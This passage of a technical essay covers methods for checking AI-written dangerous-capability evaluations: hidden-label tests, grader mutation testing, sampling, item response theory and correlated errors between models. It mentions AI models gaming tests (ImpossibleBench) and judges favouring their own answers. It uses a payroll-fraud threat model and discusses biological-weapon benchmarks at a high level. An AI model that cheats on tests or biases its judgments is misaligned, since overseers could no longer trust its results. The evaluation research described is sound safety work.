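Alturayeif and colleagues describe a model that wrongly linked an aerospace requirement to a design note. The requirement was to make data available to other parts of the software through a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that a program reuses in a circle. The note explained how to tell when a ring buffer is full or empty. The model answered that the design fulfilled the requirement "by providing a suitable mechanism". The explanation sounds right because both texts mention ring buffers. A payroll task that mentions a login could get an equally convincing explanation even if the clerk's password is in a shared file.

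When a generator links a task to the threat model, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the link is correct if the generator gives one almost as often for false links. Suppose 70% of a generator's links are correct, and it writes a plausible explanation for 98% of the correct links and 90% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, reading a plausible explanation should raise a reviewer's probability that the link is correct only from 70% to 72%.

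### Hiding the label

A better test is to hide the generator's label and ask someone else to assign the task to a statement:

1. Remove the label, the stated reason and any file names that give the answer away.
2. Give the task to a reader with the list of statements and two more options, "none of these" and "more than one".
3. Mix in some tasks that belong to no statement, to find out whether the reader ever chooses "none of these".
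4. Compare the reader's answers with the hidden labels, and examine every disagreement.

The reader can be a person or a different language model. Rerunning the generator is a poor choice because it may repeat the original mistake. The extra tasks in the third step are especially important when the reader is a language model, since Alturayeif and colleagues found in early trials that their model tended to link almost everything.

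Suppose a reader picks the hidden label for 85% of correct links and 10% of false ones. With the same 70% starting point, a match raises the link's probability of being correct to 95%, and a mismatch lowers it to 28%. These rates are invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate the real ones from tasks whose links are already known to be correct or false.

The raw rate of agreement can mislead if most tasks concern one statement. If 80% of the labels are "forged request", a reader who gives that answer every time agrees with 80% of them without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between people who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

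*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The lazy reader gets a *κ* of 0. If the labels are spread evenly over seven categories, a reader who matches 80% of them gets about 0.77.

The generator may be right even when a reader disagrees with it. The students in the tracing experiments could not agree on the true links, so it is worth using at least two readers. A disagreement can also reveal a gap in the task. If both readers assign T3 to "the clerk accepts a forged request" and neither mentions the second attempt, the task may be missing the simulated clerk's first refusal.

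Even a perfect match shows only that the task appears to be about the right step. Readers who see the word "login" will probably choose the login statement, whatever the task requires. A stricter version also hides the instructions and asks the reader to name the step from a record of what the target model did in a successful run. If the model only opened a file and copied out a password, the reader is much less likely to label the run as stealing a login.

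Evaluators can automate parts of this. The coverage measure by Tambon and colleagues matches tests to requirements without using the generator's label or explanation. An evaluator could compare its matches with the hidden labels and have people read only the disagreements, although surface wording can also mislead this measure.

### What outside readers can check

People outside the developer cannot apply any of these tests if they never see a task. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of their time. Under STREAM, a report should include one example item and answer from each benchmark. None of the three included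 an example question for any of its chemical or biological benchmarks.

The Claude report, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. A reader could not tell whether the questions required facts or plans, or whether a general summary would count as a correct answer. Without those details, a reader could not match even one question to a step in a threat model. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so later ones may include more of this information.

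The name of a public benchmark isn't always enough either. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the earlier o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test with one correct choice per question. When the test's developers used their recommended format, in which a model must pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A link that names only the benchmark would cover both formats, although only the second shows a difference between the models.

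Developers have reason to keep tasks private, since a published example could reveal dangerous information or end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues answer that a developer can black out the most sensitive details, such as the name of a pathogen, and that publishing one question carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

A single example shows what kind of task a benchmark contains, but it is weak evidence about the other tasks, especially if the developer chose it. If 30% of the tasks do not test what their labels claim, one task drawn at random has a 30% chance of exposing the problem, and ten have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Few developers would publish ten tasks on a biological threat, but they could let an independent reviewer draw the sample and run the hidden-label test in private. The reviewer could then publish the rate of agreement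 and, if the list of steps is not too sensitive, the number of tasks for each step, including steps with none.

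## Checking generated evaluations before relying on them

A task can have a correct link to the threat model but still crash, be impossible to solve or accept wrong answers. Nobody can study a thousand generated tasks closely, so evaluators should start with the checks that take the least effort and save the more demanding ones for tasks that pass.

| Check | What it takes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
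| Does the task run and return a real score? | A few minutes of computing | Crashes, missing files, scores that are always zero |
| Can anyone solve it? | A reference solution or a person's attempt | Missing information, contradictory instructions |
| Does the grader reject planted wrong answers? | A correct run and a list of deliberate errors | A grader that accepts incomplete or wrong work |
| Do the scores separate models known to differ? | Several models and many runs | Tasks that are too easy, too hard or beside the point |
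| Do the scores predict anything outside the test? | A laboratory experiment or a trial with people | Tasks that measure something other than the ability to cause harm |

Besides cost, the reason for this order is that some checks are informative only if earlier ones pass. A grader's rejection of wrong answers means nothing if it also rejects the right one, and tasks that nobody can solve won't show a difference between two models. Evaluators should also repair failed tasks where they can, because deleting them may leave gaps in coverage. For example, if most of the crashes are in tasks about obtaining the clerk's login, deleting those tasks leaves that step untested.

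### Does the task run?

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often generated evaluations work the first time. Language models wrote evaluations for 20 AI agents, such as a trip planner and a program that processes medical documents. Each agent had one general and one specific set of requirements, so each generation method produced 40 evaluations. These evaluations tested the quality of ordinary agents, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities can break in the same ways.

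Zhou and colleagues counted an evaluation as successful only if its code ran without errors and gave meaningful results. An evaluation failed if every score was zero, if it ran on invented data, or if it treated the agent's own output as the correct answer.

| How Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the evaluation | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|
| From a single prompt | 7 (17.5%) |
| As a coding assistant with the agent's source code | 24 (60%) |
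| With records of the agent's runs as well | 14 (35%) |
| With the records and a planning stage | 12 (30%) |
| With the records, planning and evaluation guidance (EvalAgent) | 26 (65%) |

The 60% figure is too high, because some of those evaluations ran on stand-in data instead of the agent's real behaviour. EvalAgent's guidance consists of written procedures, code templates and current software library documentation. Without the documentation, its success rate fell to 20%. Nine of its 14 failures came from the same mistake with one library's default setting, and correcting it would raise the rate to an estimated 87.5%.

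Evaluations from the planning method without guidance often ran without crashing but misread the records and returned only zeros. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, those zeros could be false negatives, so a generated grader should stop with an error when it cannot read a run's records.

Code that runs can also give plausible but worthless scores. One generated evaluation rated travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so a note that a museum was closed scored as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's evaluations to those from the planning method in 79.5% of comparisons. They judged qualities such as relevance and clear code, so their preference doesn't show that the scores were correct.

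A quick way to find bad tasks is to run each one with a known solution and with an empty answer. On an ordinary task, the solution should pass and the empty answer should fail. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses this check on coding tasks that a language model had altered so that no honest solution could pass, which means the original solution and the empty answer should both fail. One of them passed on 8.8% of the tasks with one kind of alteration and 3.4% of those with another, so the developers removed those tasks.

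### Can anyone solve it?

A graph search like PropensityBench's can show that an agent is able to gather the facts it needs. A full reference solution is better evidence that the task can be solved, but it may solve a different problem from the one in the instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that looks for such mismatches.

BenchGuard gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. Following a single prompt, the model works out what the task requires, then checks whether the solution is right, whether the grader measures what the instructions require, whether the instructions leave anything out, and whether the environment works. The model then merges duplicate findings. Ordinary programs also run some fixed checks.

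Tu and colleagues tried the tool on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. They found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution used another. Another task required drugs to be written in a chemical notation, but the grader checked for their ordinary names, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

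Those 12 defects can't show how many the tool missed, because the audit itself had found them. The second test was fairer because it compared the audit with experts' independent revisions to 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks from a benchmark called BIXBench. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 separate issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them exactly. Five models together identified 20 and pointed to the right area for three more. The whole audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

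The five models also produced 383 findings in total, including duplicates, and most did not exactly match an issue the experts had corrected. Some of these unmatched findings seem to be real defects. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts' revisions didn't address it. Sorting the unmatched findings took under an hour, so the false alarms are manageable.

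BenchGuard's main gap for generated evaluations is that it compares the four parts only with each other, not with the threat model. A payroll task that leaves the clerk's password in a shared file could pass the audit. An evaluator could add the linked statement from the threat model as a fifth part and check whether the task requires the step it describes. Tu and colleagues did not test this addition.

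### Planting wrong answers to test the grader

Mutation analysis means planting known defects to see whether tests detect them. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) defines the mutation score as the percentage of altered programs that a set of tests can distinguish from the original. To test a grader, the evaluator alters a correct run instead of a program.

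Suppose the task is to change one employee's bank details to the group's account. The evaluator starts with a correct run and makes 20 copies, each with one error introduced.

| Planted error | Copies | Rejected by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports success but changes nothing | 3 | 3 |
| It changes the wrong employee's details | 4 | 4 |
| It enters the wrong account number | 5 | 5 |
| It fills in the form but does not save it | 3 | 3 |
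| It saves the change and then reverses it | 2 | 2 |
| It changes the right employee's details and everyone else's | 3 | 0 |

The grader caught 17 of the 20 planted defects (85%). It missed the other three, which involved changing everyone's details, because it checks only the intended victim's record. Changing everyone's details would alert the company long before payday, so the group would get no money. One extra rule in the grader would catch all three, so the list of missed defects is more useful than the percentage.

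A planted change may also turn out to be harmless. If the evaluator adds spaces to the account number and the bank ignores them, the altered run is still correct and the grader should accept it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains why duplicates and harmless changes should not count:

mutation score = defects detected / (defects planted − duplicates − harmless changes)

If one of the three missed changes had been harmless, the score would be 17 out of 19, or 89%. No general procedure can determine whether a change to a program is harmless, so difficult cases need a person or a separate check.

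A grader that rejects everything would score 100% on incorrect runs, so the evaluator must also test it on correct runs that take different routes. If the task allows any route, one run could use the clerk's login and another could use a forged request.

Evaluators can test reviewers and auditing tools the same way. They can delete a file from one task, change a name in the instructions for another and leave a password in a third, then count how many of these defects the reviewers or tools find.

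In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) applied mutation analysis to two benchmarks in which agents use simulated everyday apps and office software. AppWorld's graders rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value.

The results were much worse for runs that completed the task but also changed something nobody had asked for. In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last action in 48 tasks, and 39 of the altered runs passed. In 33 of those, repeating the action added no record to the database, but in the other six it had a real effect, such as sending a coworker a second payment request. When called once after the agent submitted a form, WorkArena's grader passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

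An evaluator who planted only missing and wrong work would have given both graders a perfect score. Abrich chose the changes after reading the graders' code, which may partly explain the contrast. The AppWorld defect was easy to repair. A rule that counted new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

Realistic errors are harder to invent for free-form answers, such as laboratory advice. *Mubric* (2026) draws them from real answers. A language model compares a better and a worse answer to the same task, lists what is wrong with the worse one, and groups recurring faults into patterns, such as leaving out a requirement. A language model can then plant these faults in other answers. *Mubric* uses this method to write grading rubrics, but the altered answers could also test whether an existing judge notices the faults.

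### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

An 85% mutation score would be misleading if real faults were harder to detect than planted ones. Just and colleagues tested this on 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 planted ones, each a small change such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also detected planted faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of planted fault, and the remaining 17% had no useful counterpart among planted faults. How well tests detected planted faults was a better predictor of how well they detected real ones than the share of the program's statements they ran.

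Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by a program resembled real ones. Faults that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, so a score based on them may understate how well a test detects real faults.

The evidence for tests written by language models is more mixed. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected more than 100,000 tests from 11 models. Mutation scores helped identify which models wrote better tests when the code was correct. The method did not apply when the code might already be faulty, because it requires tests that pass on the unaltered program, which excludes any test that reveals an existing fault.

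If the reference solution is wrong, planting errors in it doesn't show whether the grader would accept a correct answer, so the solution needs checking first.

These studies all concern faults in programs. Some defects in a dangerous-capability task, such as a simulated clerk who is much more trusting than a real one, have no obvious counterpart in programs. A high mutation score is good evidence that a grader can detect the kinds of error planted, but weak evidence about anything else.

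### How many tasks to inspect

People will usually be able to inspect only a sample. The calculation for ruling out other readings of an ambiguous text also works for defects. If a random sample of *n* tasks contains none, the highest defect rate *d* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an evaluator inspects 60 randomly chosen tasks and finds no defects, the 95% upper confidence limit on the defect rate is about 5%, so the evaluator can't rule out nearly 50 defective tasks in a set of 1,000. If the sample contains one defect, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

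The rule assumes that reviewers notice every defect in the tasks they check. If they notice only 85%, the limit after finding none in 60 tasks rises from 4.9% to 5.7%, and if they notice half, it rises to almost 10%. Planting a few defects in the sample is a good way to estimate what share reviewers notice.

The tasks must also be a random sample, and their defects must be independent. If all 60 are variants of six templates, the reviewers have effectively inspected only six tasks, and finding no defects in six rules out only defect rates above 39%. Inspecting one variant from each of 60 templates would be better.

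Even a 5% defect rate can be serious if the defects are concentrated in one step. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks test the forged request, which is the bottleneck. A random sample of 60 would include only about three of them, so evaluators could easily miss that nearly all 50 are broken. They should therefore sample each important step separately.

### Telling models apart

Once the tasks and graders work, an evaluator can test whether the scores separate models known to differ. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, did this for a tool of the same name, which Anthropic released in December 2025. Bloom generates tests of how often a model shows a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and how severely. The user describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. The tool then works in four stages:

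1. **Understanding.** A language model works out what the behaviour is, how it arises and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** It writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and an environment for the target model.
3. **Rollout.** It plays the user and simulates the tools' responses until the target model shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge reports on the whole set.

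Gupta and colleagues report that developing these evaluations took only a few days. They tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination of model and behaviour. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

To check whether Bloom's scores were meaningful, its developers gave Claude models system prompts (standing instructions hidden from the user) that told them to show one of ten quirks, such as forming emotional bonds with users. They ran 50 scenarios on each prompted model and 50 on the same model without the prompt. Neither the model that ran the scenarios nor the judge could see the prompts. Bloom clearly distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where transcripts showed that the unprompted model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one.

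This is a good result, and the exception looks more like a poor choice of quirk than a failure of Bloom. But a model told to behave oddly may do so more obviously than one that learned to in training, so the result is weaker evidence about Bloom's performance on subtle cases.

Gupta and colleagues also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared these labels with the scores from 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores. The comparison favours these two models somewhat, because the researchers had refined the judge's prompts by studying the two models' mistakes.

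The results also depended on which models wrote and ran the scenarios. For a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more politically charged ones. In another comparison, four models ran the same scenarios on a Claude model prompted to become increasingly peppy. The prompted and ordinary versions differed by about 6 points out of 10 when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the scenarios, but by only about 1 point when GPT-5 did. Scores from different versions of a generator are therefore comparable only if someone has tested both versions on the same target models. Gupta and colleagues advise users to report the full configuration with every result.

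### Why a known-capable model is harder to obtain

Bloom measures what a model tends to do, and a system prompt can change those tendencies, for example by making the model promote itself or flatter users. Because a system prompt can't give a model the ability to break into a network, evaluators need another kind of comparison to confirm that a capability test can detect that ability.

A generated evaluation can be checked by running it on a stronger model, but the evidence that the model is stronger comes from other evaluations, which may have the same faults. Strong models may also refuse to answer, as three did on one *ABC-Bench* task. Training a model on dangerous material would provide a clearer comparison, but it would create the danger that the evaluation is meant to detect.

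Human experts are a safer comparison, although they may not do well on the test either. *ABC-Bench* collected 175 hours of work from biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience. They averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on the three tasks, and every AI model tested did better than the median expert. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by the benchmark's developers, notes that all three tasks required programming, where experts most consistently fell behind. Experts may therefore score low because they are poor programmers, and AI models may score high partly because they program well.

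An evaluator can check a generated evaluation by making a model less capable and seeing whether its score falls. This is easier than making a model more capable, since the evaluator can remove its tools, cut its token budget or use an older version. A lower score shows that the evaluation responds to ability, but not that it measures the ability described in the threat model. Removing a web browser, for example, would lower the score on many tasks unrelated to harm.

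### Ranking models that are close together

Separating a model from a deliberately altered copy is fairly easy, but developers also need to know whether a new model is slightly more capable than the last. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can build evaluations that detect such small differences.

Zhu and colleagues gave an AI agent the scores of seven models on an established benchmark, along with records of the models' work. The agent had 16 hours to create about 50 new tasks and a grader that would rank models in the same order as the benchmark at a much lower cost. It could revise the tasks after trying them on the seven models. Zhu and colleagues then ran the finished evaluation on those models and three others the agent had not seen. Five models each acted as the agent for two coding benchmarks, producing ten evaluations.

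| Model that built the evaluation | Pairs in the right order, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Pairs in the right order, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 42.9% |

Half of the generated evaluations ordered fewer than 50% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Ties counted as errors, which lowers the figures a little. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro evaluation for SWE-bench Verified ordered 70% of the pairs correctly among the models used to build it, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model. Checking the evaluation only on the models used to build it would have missed this failure.

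The scores were also unreliable. In six of the ten evaluations, the models' scores were less than half as spread out as on the original benchmark. An evaluation that turns scores of 20% and 80% into 45% and 55% keeps the order but makes two very different models look almost the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest to the original SWE-bench scores, with an average error of 3 percentage points, but put most pairs of models in the wrong order or tied them.

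Part of the problem is the small number of tasks. Suppose one model would succeed 50% of the time and another 55%. If the results on 50 tasks were independent, even a perfect evaluation would rank the two correctly only about 69% of the time. Zhu and colleagues used strong candidate models, some of which probably differ by no more than five percentage points. A developer who wants to detect a small improvement will therefore need more tasks or more attempts at each, as well as a better generator.

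A further check compares scores across several tests. If two evaluations are both meant to measure skill at fraud, models' scores on them should correlate more with each other than with scores on ordinary programming. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this kind of check to 56 benchmarks and finds that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with each other. For example, a test of bias correlated at 0.57 with a test of reasoning.

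A dangerous-capability evaluation should correlate with general ability to some extent, since better programmers tend to be better hackers. But if scores on the payroll fraud tasks correlate almost perfectly with general programming scores, the tasks add little information and may have left out the persuasion that makes the fraud work.

### Which tasks still provide information

An evaluation can separate models overall even if most of its tasks no longer help. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds is

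*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates models. Take two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5, and a task with *a* = 2. If its difficulty is 0, the models succeed 27% and 73% of the time, so the task separates them well. If its difficulty is −3, both succeed more than 99% of the time and the task is almost useless for comparing them.

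*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies the theory to a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the tasks separated mid-level models well, and several also separated the best models, but none worked well for much weaker ones. The method assumes that results on different tasks are independent once the model's ability is known, which is doubtful for tasks that are near-duplicates.

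Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026). They concluded that many tasks no longer provide information, but that a set of harder ones still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

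Item response theory can show that a task separates strong models from weak ones, but not that the difference matters to someone trying to build a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that, among the publicly described benchmarks that have saturated, even those designed to capture practical laboratory skills leave out many real complications, so it is hard to be certain what saturation implies about the danger.

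### Do scores predict anything outside the test?

The most direct check is to try the same work in the real world, which is possible only for a harmless version of a dangerous step. One *ABC-Bench* task asks a model to write a program for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. A grader normally checks the program in a simulator. The developers also had OpenAI's o4-mini-high control a real robot, using a standard commercial kit. A human assistant showed the model the equipment through a webcam, loaded its programs and returned any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the correct DNA.

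The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. The developers suspect that it didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it received error messages until its program loaded. The harness may therefore have made the simulated score too low.

Three successes are a small sample. A model that succeeded only 37% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The developers also tested only one model. It had a high score and could do the work, but the experiment doesn't show that higher-scoring models do the work better than lower-scoring ones.

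A trial with people can test more of the threat model, including whether the actor can use the AI model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS reports. The researchers randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that model stages of producing a virus. The researchers chose AI models that did well on relevant biology benchmarks and used them without safety classifiers, so refusals were less likely to hide any benefit.

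On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 participants with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Despite the models' benchmark scores, access to them gave participants no clear advantage.

However, the trial does not rule out that the AI models helped. So few people finished that, by a rough calculation, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the completion rate less than half the time. People with AI models were ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. On growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the results across tasks and estimated that AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the chance of success,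 to 2.62.

The participants' experience suggests where benchmarks and practice differ. They got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but had more trouble with the DNA task, where the AI models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that a written answer can't.

The two laboratory results came from different circumstances, so they don't necessarily conflict. When an AI model with a robot assembled DNA in three out of three attempts, the robot did the physical work, and the kit and its instructions specified which materials to use. When AI models did not significantly help novices with a similar task, the novices had to choose materials and do the work by hand. The first result is more relevant to a threat model with a well-equipped laboratory, and the second to one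 with untrained individuals.

Trials of this kind are too slow to repeat for every release. By the time Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, developers had released newer models. Evaluators could still use the trial to check a generated evaluation by running it on the same mid-2025 models, where these are still available, and seeing whether it gives high scores for growing cells and low ones for choosing DNA sequences. Five tasks would be too few for a firm conclusion, but an evaluation whose scores reversed this pattern would need revising before anyone used it on a newer model.

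## Problems that arise because a language model wrote the evaluation

Language models can do much of the checking described so far, such as auditing tasks, matching them to the threat model and grading runs. But if a language model also wrote the tasks, the checker may miss the same things the writer missed. Classical test generation mostly avoids this problem because a search program derives the tests and an engineer reviews them, and the two rarely fail for the same reason.

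### When the checker shares the generator's mistakes

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 payroll tasks and misreads the threat model in 100 of them. One checker, whose mistakes are independent of the generator's, misses 20 of the misread tasks, while another, which tends to read the text as the generator does, misses 70.

| | Independent checker | Checker that shares the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Misread tasks | 100 | 100 |
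| Misread tasks it rejects | 80 | 30 |
| Misread tasks that remain | 20 (2% of the original set) | 70 (7%) |
| What an evaluator would expect to remain, assuming the checker misses 20% | 20 | About 8 |

The second checker also makes the generator look better. An evaluator who sees only 30 rejections would infer that the generator misread about 38 tasks and the checker caught most of them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake:

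shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the generator errs on 10% of tasks and the checker on 20%, both err on 2% of tasks when *ρ* is 0 and on 7% when *ρ* is 0.42.

Measured correlations can be nearly that high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which would leave 6.7% of the payroll tasks wrong. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones, by the formula used earlier for near-duplicate tasks. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been right over 99.9% of the time.

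Models often make the same mistakes in other subjects too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even if different companies had built them, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

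Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models in a group fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed the same 5.2% of the problems, about twice the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 17 problems.

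Wrong answer keys could also make models appear to share errors, because every model that answered correctly would be marked as making the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

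These studies compare models that answer the same questions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that none of the papers it reviews measured shared failures where one model generates code and another reviews it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) came closer in a later experiment, *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write programs, kept faulty ones, and then had the models write tests. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. Both figures are low partly because the researchers favoured faults that were hard to expose.

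Using a checker from another model family may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read truth judgements from models' internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both classifiers accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that rate rose slightly. In the payroll example, the same drop in correlation would reduce the share of wrong tasks from 6.3% to 5.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the checker's error rate would reduce it to 4.2%, so the checker's accuracy matters more than its family here.

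Using a different kind of check may help more than using a different model. *Theoria* (2026) compares a checker that examines reasoning one step at a time with two judges that assess a solution as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three made errors on only two of those. For a generated task, the second check could be a program, a person or a grader that another model writes without seeing the task's sample solution.

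Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human answers. The evaluator asks each model about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "this task requires the clerk's login" and "a model can complete this task without the clerk's login". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. In the researchers' experiments, this method caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, as they would if both had made the same misreading.

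People's mistakes are useful because they vary more than language models' mistakes, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found for programming errors in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*. Tests that models wrote often missed people's bugs, and models easily passed the tests they had written. The researchers improved the tests by giving a model both correct and incorrect programs that people had submitted. An evaluator could similarly collect misreadings of the payroll text from several people and plant them in tasks to see whether the checker detects them.

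### Judges that favour related models

A judge can also favour its own answers or those of related models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether an answer avoids commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to overlook a failure in their own answers than in those of unrelated models. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook such failures in its own answers, although it judged 97% of the criteria correctly overall. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

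This bias is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four families of open models, and no judge scored its own answers. The Qwen judge seemed to favour its family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge not at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared how much support different judges gave the same family's answers, both judges favoured their own families by 7.6 points, and the range across all four families was 3.4 to 8.4.

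Hiding model names does little if the judge responds to the models' writing style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding names removed only about 8% of the bias in a medical evaluation. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they could easily predict, and that accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference when models judged unlabeled selections from a shared list, which have no writing style. Labels alone changed the scores, so evaluators should still hide them.

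*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign of this bias among the frontier models it used as judges. Where the bias does occur, its effect depends on what the judge scores. Favouritism makes related models look more dangerous, and others relatively safe, if the judge scores how usable a dangerous answer is, but it makes related models look safer if the judge scores how well safeguards worked.

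A model that writes a test can have an advantage on it, even when something else does the grading. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked three models to write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, which all three then translated into English. When one model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, it ranked itself first. On average, the models placed themselves 0.26 to 0.55 ranks higher than the other two models placed them. When an unrelated program judged the translations, the advantage fell to 0.09 to 0.24 ranks. The effect was strongest in languages the models wrote poorly, so it may be weaker for tasks in English.

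A program should therefore grade the result where possible. Otherwise, the judge should be unrelated to both the generator and the target model, though such relationships may not be obvious. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data that the judge or a related model had written. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge's scores with correct answers separately for each model it evaluates. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, experts could supply those answers for a sample of each target model's runs.

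### Tasks beyond the generator's own ability

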